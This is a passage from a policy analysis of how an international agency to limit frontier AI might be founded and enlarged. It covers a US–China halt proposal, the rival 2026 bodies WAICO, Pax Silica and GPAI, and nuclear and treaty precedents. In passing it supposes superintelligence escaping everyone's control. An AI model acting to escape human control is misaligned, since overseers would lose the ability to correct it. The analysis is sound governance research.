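A single discovery could shorten this timetable. According to one cited estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. But the historical rate reflects the work of researchers around the world with plenty of chips. MIRI thinks a state with little computing power would need many years to cancel the coalition's advantage through research alone, which is probably right if the state has to do that research by itself.

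### Rivalry, sovereignty and force

The most obvious objection is that the two founders are rivals. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its plan to wartime alliances between enemies. The Western powers fought beside the Soviet Union against Germany, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that superintelligence would be at least as serious a threat to the United States and China.

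Those allies were fighting an enemy that was already invading other countries. MIRI concedes that the danger from AI is less clear and that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, whereas the halt might have to last for decades. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with hotlines, declarations and advance notice of large training runs. They also assume that the founders would distrust each other, so each would do its own checking and receive everything the technical body learned.

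Chips would still be a difficult subject because the United States would have to give up much of its present policy. Under the draft, it would approve sales of AI chips to China by default as long as inspectors could monitor the chips, although it could still veto sales of chipmaking equipment. It was moving the other way in November 2026, when it announced the tighter export rule in the week of President Trump's planned visit to China, amid divisions within his administration (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026).

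Other governments might object more to the loss of sovereignty. Their developers would have to show training code and data to a body that shared what it learned with the United States and China, home to their strongest competitors. Some states might prefer to join a coalition of middle powers. Scher and colleagues answer that a small Council can change the rules quickly, and that sensitive facilities could have less intrusive inspections. Some critics fear that all this monitoring would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that an uncontrolled race could leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people. That supports having some agreement, but it does not explain why only two governments should run it.

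The authors defend the threat of force on the grounds that outsiders will take the rules more seriously if they know the possible consequences of breaking them. Attackers would have to limit harm to civilians, publish their reasons and stop once the danger had passed. As precedents, the authors cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges in about 2010 and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, however. Attacking a data centre in Russia or India, which do, would be far more dangerous, and neither country would have promised not to retaliate. The founders might therefore have to offer such states a seat on the Council, while relying on threats against weaker ones.

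Algorithmic progress may be the hardest problem for an agreement to solve. The draft would forbid members to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, and would give asylum to people who reported it. The authors estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But the ban would not bind researchers in a state that stayed out, and AI systems can now do part of the work.

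Scher and colleagues assumed in 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. They warned that if models gained that ability, governments would need to control how people ran them as well as how developers trained new ones. By November 2026, METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. If open-weight models reach the same level, a state could become a risk by running a downloaded model, and the founders would need the cooperation of every country with a large stock of chips.

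## Rival AI organisations and the states outside them

Scher and colleagues' draft would require the United States and China to found one organisation together. In 2026 each was recruiting members for its own. China's is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in July 2026 and had 38 signatories a month later. The United States' is Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, which grew from seven signatories to 25 in under eight months. The older Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which Canada and France first proposed, began in June 2020 with 15 members, including the United States but not China.

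The three are the best available evidence of which states join when a capability leader asks, and of what the leader has to offer. None is an AI agency, because none limits frontier development or sends inspectors to data centres.

### What members promise and receive

WAICO's members have promised very little so far. The organisation is based in Shanghai and aims to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Those aims do not limit what a member's companies may build.

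Most of the 38 signatories may not yet be bound by the agreement. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said at a November briefing that China's legislature had ratified the agreement and that China was taking the lead in doing so. This suggests few other signatories, if any, had ratified by then. The spokesman also invited more countries to join and said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building AI skills in poorer countries.

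Pax Silica has fewer signatories and asks more of them. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the US think tank ITIF, counts 35 signatories of the June 2026 "AI Opportunity Statement" and 25 of the original Pax Silica Declaration. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported that the statement commits governments to favour pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. The non-binding Declaration covers cooperation on minerals, energy, chips and data centres.

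Only ten states signed the third and most specific text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect them, and proposed five working groups, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The three texts had 35, 25 and 10 signatories, which fits the trade-off Guey and colleagues describe, in which a group gives up depth as it adds members.

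GPAI has always been a forum for experts and officials. Its members support responsible AI that respects human rights and democratic values, and they share the resulting research. In July 2024 it joined with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, and its membership rose from 29, counting the European Union, to 44. This was GPAI's largest single gain, and it came from merging with an existing organisation rather than recruiting members one at a time.

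| | WAICO | Pax Silica | GPAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | July 2026, with 29 signatories | December 2025, with 7 | June 2020, with 15 |
| Later size | 38 in August and November 2026 | 25 by August 2026 | 29, then 44 with the OECD in 2024 |
| Commitments | General aims on cooperation and safe, fair AI | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains; ten states also agree to protect sensitive technology | Responsible AI, human rights and democratic values |
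| Who may join | China says all countries are welcome | States that Washington regards as trusted partners | States that share the partnership's values |
| Benefits | Training and help for poorer countries | Investment, easier shipping and a place in the supply chain | Shared research and advice |

The United States has promised more benefits than it is known to have funded. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into the Pax Silica Fund. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Even the full amount would buy only 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 320 for each of the 25 signatories, at the price Scher and colleagues give for 2025 (about $500,000 for 16 chips).

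Other offers are more practical. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) describes a "Pax Pass" to speed valuable AI goods across borders and a workforce programme with Stanford University. In August the State Department invited bids to build a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama, offering the winner up to $50 million. The public listing for the same programme gave its total funding as $0, and the department had not explained the discrepancy by mid-November.

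China has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries, according to state media. If all of them went to WAICO's other 37 signatories, each would get about 135. China's open-weight models are the most valuable thing it supplies, but they are free to members and non-members alike, so they give a state no reason to join WAICO, like the payments to France and Pakistan that Coe discusses. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reports that users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, against 418 million downloads in 2026 for Google's Gemma.

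### Who joined Pax Silica

Pax Silica's record shows what each group of entrants could contribute. The classification below is approximate because several states fit more than one group.

| Date | New signatories | Running total | What they mainly add |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel | 7 | The leading AI companies, memory chips, chipmaking materials, minerals |
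| January–February 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates, India | 10 | Cheap energy, investment funds, engineers |
| March–May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, Philippines, Norway | 14 | Electricity, telecoms equipment, nickel and other minerals |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Panama, Paraguay, Portugal | 24 | Minerals, shipping routes, industrial equipment; some mainly use AI |
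| July 2026 | Italy | 25 | A large market |

The total leaves out the European Union, which signed in June, and the Netherlands, whose status is unclear. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* names the Netherlands among the countries that met on launch day. IANS reported in June that it was a new signatory, while other lists describe it as a partner that has not signed. The uncertainty matters because ASML's dominance in advanced chipmaking machines makes it the supplier Pax Silica most needs. ASML also had one of the strongest reasons to hesitate, since some Dutch officials and firms worried in 2026 that closer cooperation would bring further limits on its sales to China.

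None of the 18 states that signed Pax Silica after its founding was a capability leader. Even the founding group had only one clear leader, the United States, because Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. If "capability" means building frontier systems, Pax Silica's growth did not follow it. Control over inputs explains the growth much better, since the United States recruited Gulf states with money and energy within five weeks of the launch, and the Philippines and Chile, which have minerals, within seven months.

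The Nuclear Suppliers Group also started with seven members, and it took fifteen years to reach 26. Pax Silica grew faster partly because a government that signs the Pax Silica Declaration can carry on much as before, whereas a new member of the suppliers' group had to restrict its own exports, which sometimes hurt its own companies. Pax Silica's growth is therefore poor evidence that an AI agency with binding rules could expand as quickly.

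Promised benefits seem to have mattered most to the poorer signatories. The Philippines signed in April 2026 alongside plans for a 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila. Panama signed in June, and the State Department announced its cargo project there seven weeks later. But the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the zone said in May that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, denied having sought immunity. Farmers' organisations also opposed the zone, and critics in the Philippine Congress objected on grounds of sovereignty.

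The November declaration suggests that joining early is an advantage. Its ten signatories are the seven founders and the next three countries to sign. These ten are setting up the working groups that will decide what cooperation involves, without the fifteen countries that joined later, which include Germany, Europe's largest economy. The State Department may open the groups to the fifteen, but they would be joining work whose terms they had not written, as did most of the states that attended the IAEA's founding conference.

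### Who joined WAICO

China is the only capability leader in WAICO. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Xinhua's list adds Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. A few of these states could supply something the industry needs, such as Indonesian nickel, but most mainly use AI that others have built.

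Nine more countries signed within about a month, but the foreign ministry still put the total at 38 in November. China had proposed the organisation a year earlier, so these governments had probably more or less decided to join before the ceremony and needed a few more weeks. It is unclear whether WAICO can attract states beyond its early signatories.

What China offers easily explains WAICO's membership. Governments that cannot build frontier systems get training and a part in an intergovernmental body, and they give up almost nothing in return. President Xi told the July summit that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" and that no single country should monopolise it. China also submitted a paper to the UN that month affirming each state's right to choose its own path in digital technology. That principle appeals to governments that dislike outside interference, but it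 would fit badly with an agency whose inspectors entered data centres. If China wanted such an agency, it would have to persuade WAICO's members to accept something close to the opposite of what attracted them. This is an inference, since WAICO has not yet tried to regulate anyone.

### Does alignment decide who gets in?

Davis argues that admission to international AI bodies depends much more on geopolitical alignment than on what an applicant can build. On this view, members admit friendly states and keep out those friendly with their rivals.

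GPAI's treatment of China is the best evidence for the argument. No outsider to any of these bodies has gained capability faster than China since 2023, yet GPAI did not admit it. The other two groups divide as expected, with the United States outside WAICO and China outside Pax Silica. Alignment would also explain why Pax Silica includes El Salvador and Paraguay, which have little to do with making chips.

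The overlaps between the groups provide a rough numerical check. If two bodies drew their *m* and *n* members at random from the 193 members of the United Nations, they would share *mn*/193 countries on average.

- GPAI had 28 member countries before the OECD merger, and Pax Silica has 25 signatories. By chance they would share 3.6 countries (28 × 25 ÷ 193). They actually share 12.
- WAICO has 38 signatories. By chance it would share 4.9 countries with Pax Silica (38 × 25 ÷ 193). Membership lists show two, Kazakhstan and Singapore.

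Compared with what chance would predict, the two groups that include the United States have over three times as many members in common, while the rival groups have fewer than half as many. Alignment could explain this, but rich countries also tend to join more international bodies of every kind, which would raise the first overlap, and the second is based on very small numbers.

Some governments don't fit the averages. They have joined rival organisations, and none of them seems to have regarded its choice as a declaration of loyalty. Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica Declaration on 26 June and the WAICO agreement on 16 July. Singapore founded one group and joined the other. Brazil and Serbia belong to both GPAI and WAICO.

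India is also a difficult case for Davis. Pax Silica left India out in December 2025, which drew criticism from Indian opposition politicians, and then admitted it ten weeks later. India's relations with Washington and Beijing probably didn't change enough in that time to explain the reversal. It is more likely that India's engineers and growing chip industry made it useful. Taiwan is important in chipmaking and took part in the first summit, but it has not signed. Its disputed status as a state probably kept it out, as it would under Scher and colleagues' draft. Canada has remained an observer despite being a close US ally, and neither alignment nor capability explains its position.

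Alignment therefore predicts fairly well that each leader's group will exclude the other leader. It is much less useful for predicting what the states in between will do, because inputs and promised benefits seem to have influenced which of them joined and when. Alignment also doesn't explain whether the group or the state decided on membership. WAICO invites everyone, so countries missing from its list have presumably chosen not to join. Washington seems to select its partners, so the term "admission" fits its group better than it fits WAICO.

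Davis's argument is also strongest for bodies that lose little by excluding a capable state. GPAI controls nothing that a Chinese model could undermine, so leakage never gave it a reason to admit China. The nuclear organisations did have controls that an excluded state could undermine. The United States included the Soviet Union among the first seven members of the suppliers' group in the middle of the Cold War, because controls that didn't cover Soviet exports would have been easy to evade. Judging by the nuclear record, an AI agency with real restrictions to protect would probably face similar pressure to include a rival. The AI groups of 2026 don't test this inference, because no state outside the United States and China became a capability leader while they were recruiting.

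### A threat over membership

In August 2026 the US State Department was preparing to tell dozens of countries that they would be excluded from the US-led coalition if they also joined the rival one, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). The department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement warning them against "duplicative initiatives". According to The Next Web, the draft included the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" but named neither China nor WAICO.

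The letter was undated, and the department had not sent it when The Next Web described it in mid-August. It is therefore evidence that US officials were willing to consider coercion over membership, but not that they used it. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in China's state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese observers who call the demand coercive and expect it to fail. Beijing has an interest in predicting failure, but the weakness behind the prediction is real.

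In the terms of Verdier's model, a threat of expulsion makes the reward for joining and the penalty for refusing the same thing, because the state would lose only the benefits of membership. The group has so far provided only a few announcements and an unfunded programme, so an expelled state would lose very little. A small mineral exporter might lose about as much by giving up WAICO's training places. The threat would be more serious if expulsion also meant losing access to American chips, but the draft, as Reuters and The Next Web describe it, did not say so.

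Expulsions would also hurt the group that carried them out. If the United States removed Kazakhstan, the coalition would lose a source of the minerals it is meant to secure. If it removed Singapore, the coalition would lose a founder. Singapore was still welcome in November, when it signed the San Francisco Declaration, so Washington had apparently not made the most prominent state in both groups choose between them.

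Barring Pax Silica members from WAICO could make a later agency harder to found. States that belong to both groups can carry proposals between them and might be acceptable hosts for talks. If Washington imposed such a rule and Beijing responded in kind, those states would have to leave one group, and fewer go-betweens would be available to help found an agency that included both the United States and China. But if WAICO gave its members a way to obtain technology that Pax Silica was trying to protect, the United States would have a reasonable case for making states choose between the two.

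### Calls for a body open to all

Many governments would prefer not to rely on either leader's group. In September 2026, the same month President Trump rejected global regulation at the UN, 20 countries and the European Union called for work towards an international AI body. In November, Guterres appealed to every UN member and set a one-year deadline.

These calls are almost entirely legitimacy pressure. Those making them want a say in the rules because the technology affects them, but few can offer the leaders much for agreeing or threaten them with much for refusing. In 1955 the same kind of demand led the IAEA's founders to widen their drafting process, but the United States was then creating the agency and wanted other governments to support and use it, whereas in 2026 it was not trying to create an AI agency.

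The UN already has two AI bodies, a scientific panel and a dialogue on governance, both set up in August 2025. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Neither body can compel a state to do anything. They could still be useful to a later agency, because a panel whose findings most governments accept might settle some arguments about evidence before they reach negotiators.

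Guterres does not seem to regard the leaders' groups as rivals to the UN. He attended the WAICO signing in Shanghai four months before he addressed the Security Council. His presence gave the new organisation some standing that Pax Silica lacks, because Pax Silica has no comparable link with the UN. He may also have thought it practical for the UN to keep in contact with any body that dozens of its members were joining.

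AI can change a lot in a year, which is very little time for diplomacy. If open-weight models continue to trail proprietary ones by as much as they have recently, then well before Guterres's deadline anyone will be able to download a model as capable as any on sale in November 2026. Rules drafted for those models could restrain nobody by the time negotiators finish them. Negotiators would do better to write rules for whichever models are at the frontier on a given date, and to agree on how to update those rules.

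### A coalition without the leaders

Another proposal would start without the two leaders, the United States and China. Middle powers, meaning states with substantial economies or important industries but no frontier developer, would form a coalition and agree on rules for advanced AI. They would then use their combined influence to get both leaders to accept limits too.

The case for a coalition of middle powers rests on chokepoints in the AI supply chain. Neither leader can build frontier chips without the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Other middle powers have minerals, skilled researchers or large markets that AI companies want to sell to. A country that made demands alone would be easy to ignore or punish, but a group that controlled several steps of the supply chain would be much harder to replace. A coalition would also give its members a position that did not depend on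 which leader they were closer to.

The main objection is that a superpower could get the members to leave one by one. An invented example shows why this might take few resources. Suppose ten states form a coalition that can influence a superpower only if at least eight of them stay in it. If the coalition succeeds, each member gains 6 and the superpower loses 100. If it fails, nobody gains anything.

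To break the coalition, the superpower needs only three members to leave. It can offer three of them 7 each, slightly more than the coalition is worth to them, and so give up 21 to avoid losing 100. The seven members that stay get nothing. The coalition is even easier to break if its members distrust each other. A state that expects three others to leave will see no value in staying, so it might accept an offer of 1, and the superpower could then break the coalition for 3. Threats work the same way, since a loss of 7 can move a state as easily as a gain of 7.

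The members could make it more expensive for the superpower to win them over. If the coalition could succeed with any five of its ten members, the superpower would need to win over six, at a cost of 42. If the members also agreed on a penalty of 5 for leaving, each would want more than 11 to leave, and the cost would rise to at least 66. An agreement that took effect only after enough states had ratified it would protect the first signatories from facing a superpower alone.

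However, a coalition that gets its power from chokepoints is fragile, because losing one member could remove most of that power. If its influence came mainly from ASML's machines, the superpower would need to win over only the Netherlands. A coalition whose influence was spread across many suppliers would be safer, but the AI supply chain depends on very few.

Older cases show both outcomes. In the mid-1970s the United States ended France's sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea by compensating the seller and pressing the buyer. But West European countries and Japan, acting at the same time, persuaded Intelsat's leading member to accept regional satellite systems. Those countries had a credible alternative in view. Today's middle powers mostly lack one, because they make parts of the supply chain but none of the leading models.

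Many of the natural members of a middle-power coalition have also made other commitments. Japan, South Korea, Britain, India and Germany have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and Brazil and Indonesia have joined WAICO. Those commitments are loose enough to allow a third group. But they give each leader regular private dealings with the states the coalition would need, so the leaders could start to win them over one by one before it forms.

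### Could an agency build on these groups?

WAICO matters because it already has a treaty, a secretariat in Shanghai and 38 signatories, although it has no control over technology and there is no agency yet for it to compete with. If the United States and its allies founded an agency without China, states that disliked the terms could turn to WAICO, and China would not need to spend years creating an alternative. This would be the competitive regime creation that Morse and Keohane describe, except that the competing organisation would predate the agency.

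Pax Silica is closer to something an agency could be built from. It brings together many of the suppliers that Belfield's chip agreement would need, and the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration have started to define which technologies to protect. A government that has learned to track and license chips for one purpose could use the same officials and records for another. If built, the cargo system planned for Panama might also help detect smuggled chips.

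But its members have organised to supply more AI, and to protect it from theft and foreign control. Their protective measures target hostile buyers and thieves, not dangerous systems that members' own companies might develop. The June statement leans against strict regulation in general. Washington would have to change its purpose, probably after a serious accident or scare, before it could ask these partners to accept inspectors. Some, such as the Gulf states that joined to attract data centres, might then want to leave.

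Experts at GPAI and the OECD could supply shared definitions and ways of reporting incidents. An agency would need these early, and they cause fewer disputes than limits do. But China had no part in writing them, so its government might insist on starting again.

An agency that included both leaders could in principle recruit members from both of their groups. Pax Silica and WAICO together have 61 signatories, counting Kazakhstan and Singapore, which signed both, only once. Each leader could bring in the states that trusted it, which would be quicker than approaching every state from scratch. The leaders would have to agree first, and neither group's rules would help them do so.

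Even then, about 130 members of the United Nations, more than two-thirds of the total, would still be outside. Most have little influence over the frontier today, but they can already download models that are months behind it, and some will soon host large data centres. An agency assembled from the two existing camps would later have to deal with these states as holdouts with growing capabilities, and they could object that nobody had consulted them.

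## Which pressure decides at each stage of diffusion

The 130 or so states outside both camps will gain different abilities at different times. A few may learn to build frontier systems, a few may make their own chips, and nearly all will be able to download models. The order of these changes would affect which states an AI agency needed to admit and what it could offer them.

### The seven cases compared

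| Case | Founders | What spread | Who entered, and when | Main pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | None; companies publish the models | Capability three to seven months behind the frontier | Chinese developers, the main source since 2025 | Leakage | Anyone can download the models, and no agency existed to respond |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Seven exporters, 1975 | Ability to export nuclear technology | 15 members by 1978, 26 by 1990, 48 by 2013 | Supplier co-optation | Most suppliers joined, some after decades; India and Pakistan are still outside |
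| Non-Proliferation Treaty | United States and Soviet Union, 1968 | Ability to build nuclear weapons | Willing states early, France and China in 1992; now 191 parties | Coercion, combined with payments | Almost every state joined; North Korea left |
| IAEA | Eight drafting states, then twelve, 1954–56 | Civil nuclear technology | 60 members in 1957, about 180 in 2025 | Legitimacy | Wide membership, with reserved seats for advanced states |
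| Intelsat | United States and up to 18 others, 1964 | Use of satellites, then the ability to build them | 77 members by the early 1970s, later more than 100 | Threat of bypass | The United States gave up its majority and the monopoly ended |
| Draft US–China agreement | United States and China, proposed in 2025 | Chips and better training methods | Nobody | Leakage, with coercion as the response | Not adopted |
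| AI organisations to 2026 | China (WAICO), United States (Pax Silica), Canada and France (GPAI) | Mainly the ability to use AI | WAICO grew from 29 to 38, Pax Silica from 7 to 25, GPAI from 15 to 44 | Promised benefits and co-optation of suppliers | Fast growth with few obligations |

Seven chosen cases cannot establish a general law. Three of them concern nuclear technology and involve many of the same governments, so they are closer to one long episode than to three independent tests. The draft agreement has never operated, open-weight models have no membership to enlarge, and WAICO and Pax Silica are about a year old at most. The cases also include no clubs that collapsed early or never grew. The column on the main pressure is also simplified. For example, complaints about legitimacy and competition with the Soviet Union both helped to widen the IAEA's drafting group.

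The cases can still suggest how each pressure works. The claims below about an AI agency are inferences from these cases, and each comes with a description of the evidence that would count against it.

### Four stages of diffusion

The stages describe who can do what with a particular capability. They need not arrive in order, and two capabilities can be at different stages at the same time. In late 2026, frontier systems were at the earliest stage because only the United States and China could build them. But anyone could already download hacking ability that had been at the frontier some months before, which put that ability at the last stage.

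**Two states can build frontier systems.** Two leaders that agreed on limits would still depend on foreign chip suppliers, any of which could undercut them by selling to an outsider. The need to co-opt suppliers would therefore probably decide who joined first. Legitimacy pressure would come from many more states, but most of them have little to withhold. The IAEA's drafting group likewise admitted uranium producers before India and Brazil.

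This claim would be wrong if the founders left out the chip suppliers for years and their controls still worked, or if the founders gave votes to states that had complaints but nothing to offer. Pax Silica's admission of El Salvador and Paraguay is a weak counterexample, since signing a non-binding declaration gives a newcomer very little power.

**Several states can build frontier AI systems, but all depend on the same chips.** Each new builder is a possible source of leakage, so members would want it to join the agency. Coercion would probably decide the terms of entry, because members could threaten to cut off its chips. Belfield designed the Secure Chips Agreement for roughly this situation.

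The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined a similar threat with a payment. The economist Scott Barrett explains in the opening chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006) that rich countries had to stop production from moving to poorer countries outside the agreement. From 1990 the parties paid developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying, and restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

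China's record casts doubt on how well this would work with chips. Its companies have remained within months of the frontier despite US restrictions, and its government retaliated by withholding rare earths. A smaller state with nothing comparable to withhold would be a fairer test. If it lost its supply of chips, refused to join the agency and still kept up with the frontier for several years, coercion could not be the deciding pressure.

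**Many states can build them with independent chips.** Withholding chips would no longer do outsiders much harm. Members would want to bring in the new chipmakers because they could supply other outsiders, but the chipmakers could demand votes, technology or looser rules in return. Under Verdier's condition for joining, members have to offer more because the penalty for staying out has fallen. European governments that expected to have their own satellites obtained concessions from Intelsat in much this way.

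The claim would be wrong if new chipmakers joined on terms written before they had any chips to sell, or if the founders could force them to join by other means, such as trade sanctions or withdrawing military protection. Huawei's chips will probably trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, so this stage is likely to come last.

**Anyone can download the dangerous capability.** Admitting a state would no longer keep the capability out of its hands, so limiting the capability would no longer give members much reason to enlarge the agency. They would still want outsiders to report attacks, repair software and investigate people who misused the models. Governments lose little by refusing such help, and they are more likely to refuse an agency that gave them no say in its decisions. Legitimacy would probably matter more at this stage than at any other.

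That conclusion would be wrong if only a few large data centres could run the dangerous models, because members could then keep using chips and cloud services as leverage. It would also be wrong if governments proved just as willing to help an agency in which they had no say.

### Rules that one outsider can defeat

An AI agency could have several rules, and adding one more member would matter more for some than for others. *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* repeats an example from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, in which people build dykes around an island and the lowest dyke determines how well everyone is protected. An absolute ban on a dangerous AI system would be similar, because even if nineteen of twenty capable states obeyed it, the twentieth could still build the system.

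Other rules become more useful with each state that joins. Barrett's example is technical standards, such as the languages that pilots and air traffic controllers must share. A common format for reporting AI incidents would work similarly. If its value were proportional to the number of pairs of states exchanging reports, the absence of one state out of twenty would reduce that value by only 10 per cent, since twenty states form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2) and nineteen form 171.

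Even when a rule needs every country to join, the last one can be easy to bring in if it has a strong reason to take part. Barrett describes how such an incentive helped to eradicate smallpox, which had to disappear from every country. Eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year, mostly by preventing deaths and making vaccination unnecessary. A country that eliminated the last cases would share in those savings immediately. Even so, the campaign nearly failed, partly because governments gave it so little money.

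The last state outside an AI ban might have the opposite incentive, since it would be the only one building the technology. If its government thought it could control superintelligence, every rival that joined the agency would make staying out more attractive. If it expected superintelligence to escape everyone's control, it would gain nothing from being the only builder, and the ban would resemble smallpox eradication.

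Many limits fall between the two types. If an outsider needs five years to defeat a ban, the ban's members have five years to prepare. The difference between the types is greatest when an outsider can catch up quickly and when one success is enough to cause the harm.

### Does the pressure rise and then fall?

One hypothesis is that pressure to enlarge the agency rises as capability spreads, because more outsiders matter, and later falls because the agency's rule is no longer worth signing up to. An invented example shows how this could happen with an absolute ban.

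Suppose the ban is worth 100 to the members if every capable state is inside and nothing if even one is outside. Bringing in each outsider costs 15. The members would spend 30 to bring in two outsiders and 90 to bring in six, so the pressure to enlarge the agency rises with the number of outsiders up to that point. Bringing in seven would cost 105, more than the ban is worth, so the members would recruit nobody and the pressure would disappear.

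Now suppose the agency only runs an incident-reporting system, and each new member is worth 20 to the others regardless of who else has joined. The members would have the same reason to recruit the seventh or seventieth state as the first, so the hypothesis fails in this case.

The historical cases don't test the second half of the hypothesis very well. Nuclear weapons never became so easy to build that the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost its purpose. Ratifications slowed after 1977 but sped up again after 1991, so they don't follow a single rise and fall. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has admitted no new members since 2013, but mainly because of disputes about particular applicants, and it still controls exports its members care about.

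Intelsat is the closest historical example of a fall in support. Competition gave its richer members less reason to defend the common system, yet Intelsat still had more than 100 member countries. Growing membership can therefore make it hard to see that the most capable members have stopped supporting a rule.

The hypothesis is plausible for limits that one outsider can defeat, but it is probably false for standards, reporting and shared services. An agency that combined such limits with these other functions might keep attracting members after its central limit failed. The hypothesis would be doubtful even for limits if members kept making expensive offers to outsiders after the relevant capability was available for download.

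### Admitting states in sequence

Founders may want a small club even if they hope that everyone will eventually join. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) offers a rational case for starting small and expanding over time. It argues that scholars had studied why states want international organisations but had neglected the order and speed with which those organisations admit members.

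Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the argument with eleven states around a polluted sea. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution and state 11 the loosest, and the members vote on one limit for all. If all eleven join and decide by simple majority, they will choose the limit preferred by state 6, the middle state. If only the five strictest states join, they will choose state 3's preferred limit. The five can then admit others as those states become willing to accept stricter limits.

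Downs and colleagues assume that a change needs a two-thirds majority, a voting rule that can protect a strict limit for a while. To extend the example, suppose the first five members have set the limit that state 3 prefers and then admit states 6, 7 and 8. Five of the eight members now want a looser limit, which is short of two-thirds. When state 9 joins, six of the nine do, which is enough to loosen it.

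Gilligan objects that many agreements do not require every member to do the same thing. He models a negotiation in which each state can have its own limit. In one example, without a treaty, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and a fifth, more reluctant state would emit 2.

| | All five join | The four leave out the reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
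| Each of the three other willing states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Three of the willing states cut their pollution more when the reluctant state joins. They benefit from its cuts, so the proposer can ask more of them and still leave them willing to sign. The agreement can therefore be both broad and deep. Breadth and depth do conflict when all members must share one policy, as with Europe's single currency, and the founders may then have a good reason to exclude some states.

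An AI agency would probably have both kinds of rule. A training limit would often have to be identical for all members, because if training became dangerous at the same scale everywhere, letting a reluctant state train at ten times the limit would defeat the limit's purpose. Gilligan's answer would not apply to such a limit. But the founders could bargain with each member separately over its contribution, its benefits and how long it has to build secure facilities.

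Gilligan's model also removes the temptation to stay out, because if any invited state refuses, nobody gets a treaty in that round and the bargaining starts again. In his example, the reluctant state would be slightly better off outside while the other four cut their pollution. It joins only because its refusal would stop them from cutting. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, which is serious for AI because a state that refused to sign could continue its research while the others restrained themselves.

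The Montreal Protocol, one of Gilligan's examples, came into force with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the world's consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The United States and China together have about the same share of the world's AI computing power. The remaining 18 per cent of chemical consumption could do only limited damage each year, which left time to recruit more states, but 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power is many times what one frontier training run needs.

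### When founders cannot choose the pace

The case for sequential admission depends on founders being able to wait until each candidate is ready to accept strict rules. With AI, a candidate might become capable before it is ready to accept them. The founders would then have to either admit it early and risk that it would vote to loosen the limit, or leave it free to ignore the limit.

Early admission would also increase the risk of misjudging newcomers. Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin's *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations* simulates clubs whose members vote on applicants without knowing exactly what the applicants want. Members judge states similar to themselves more accurately than dissimilar ones. The simulations covered 100 founding groups of 4 to 30 members, each run 300 times with 150 applications. The club's central position moved most when the founding group was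 small and its members clustered in separate camps.

An agency founded by the United States and China would be as small as possible and have two camps. This is outside the range that Gray and colleagues simulated, and they did not model a founder's veto, which would keep many doubtful applicants out. Their real examples suggest that the risk also exists in practice. Brazil and its partners admitted Venezuela to Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, expecting to influence Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez. A former Brazilian foreign minister later called this "a tremendous error".

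Waiting could quickly become a problem. In an example with invented numbers, a new state becomes able to build frontier systems every eight months and applies to the agency immediately. Negotiation and ratification take 24 months. By the time the members could finish with one applicant, three more states would have become capable (24 ÷ 8 = 3).

The table counts from an agency whose members include every capable state. The first newcomer appears in month 8.

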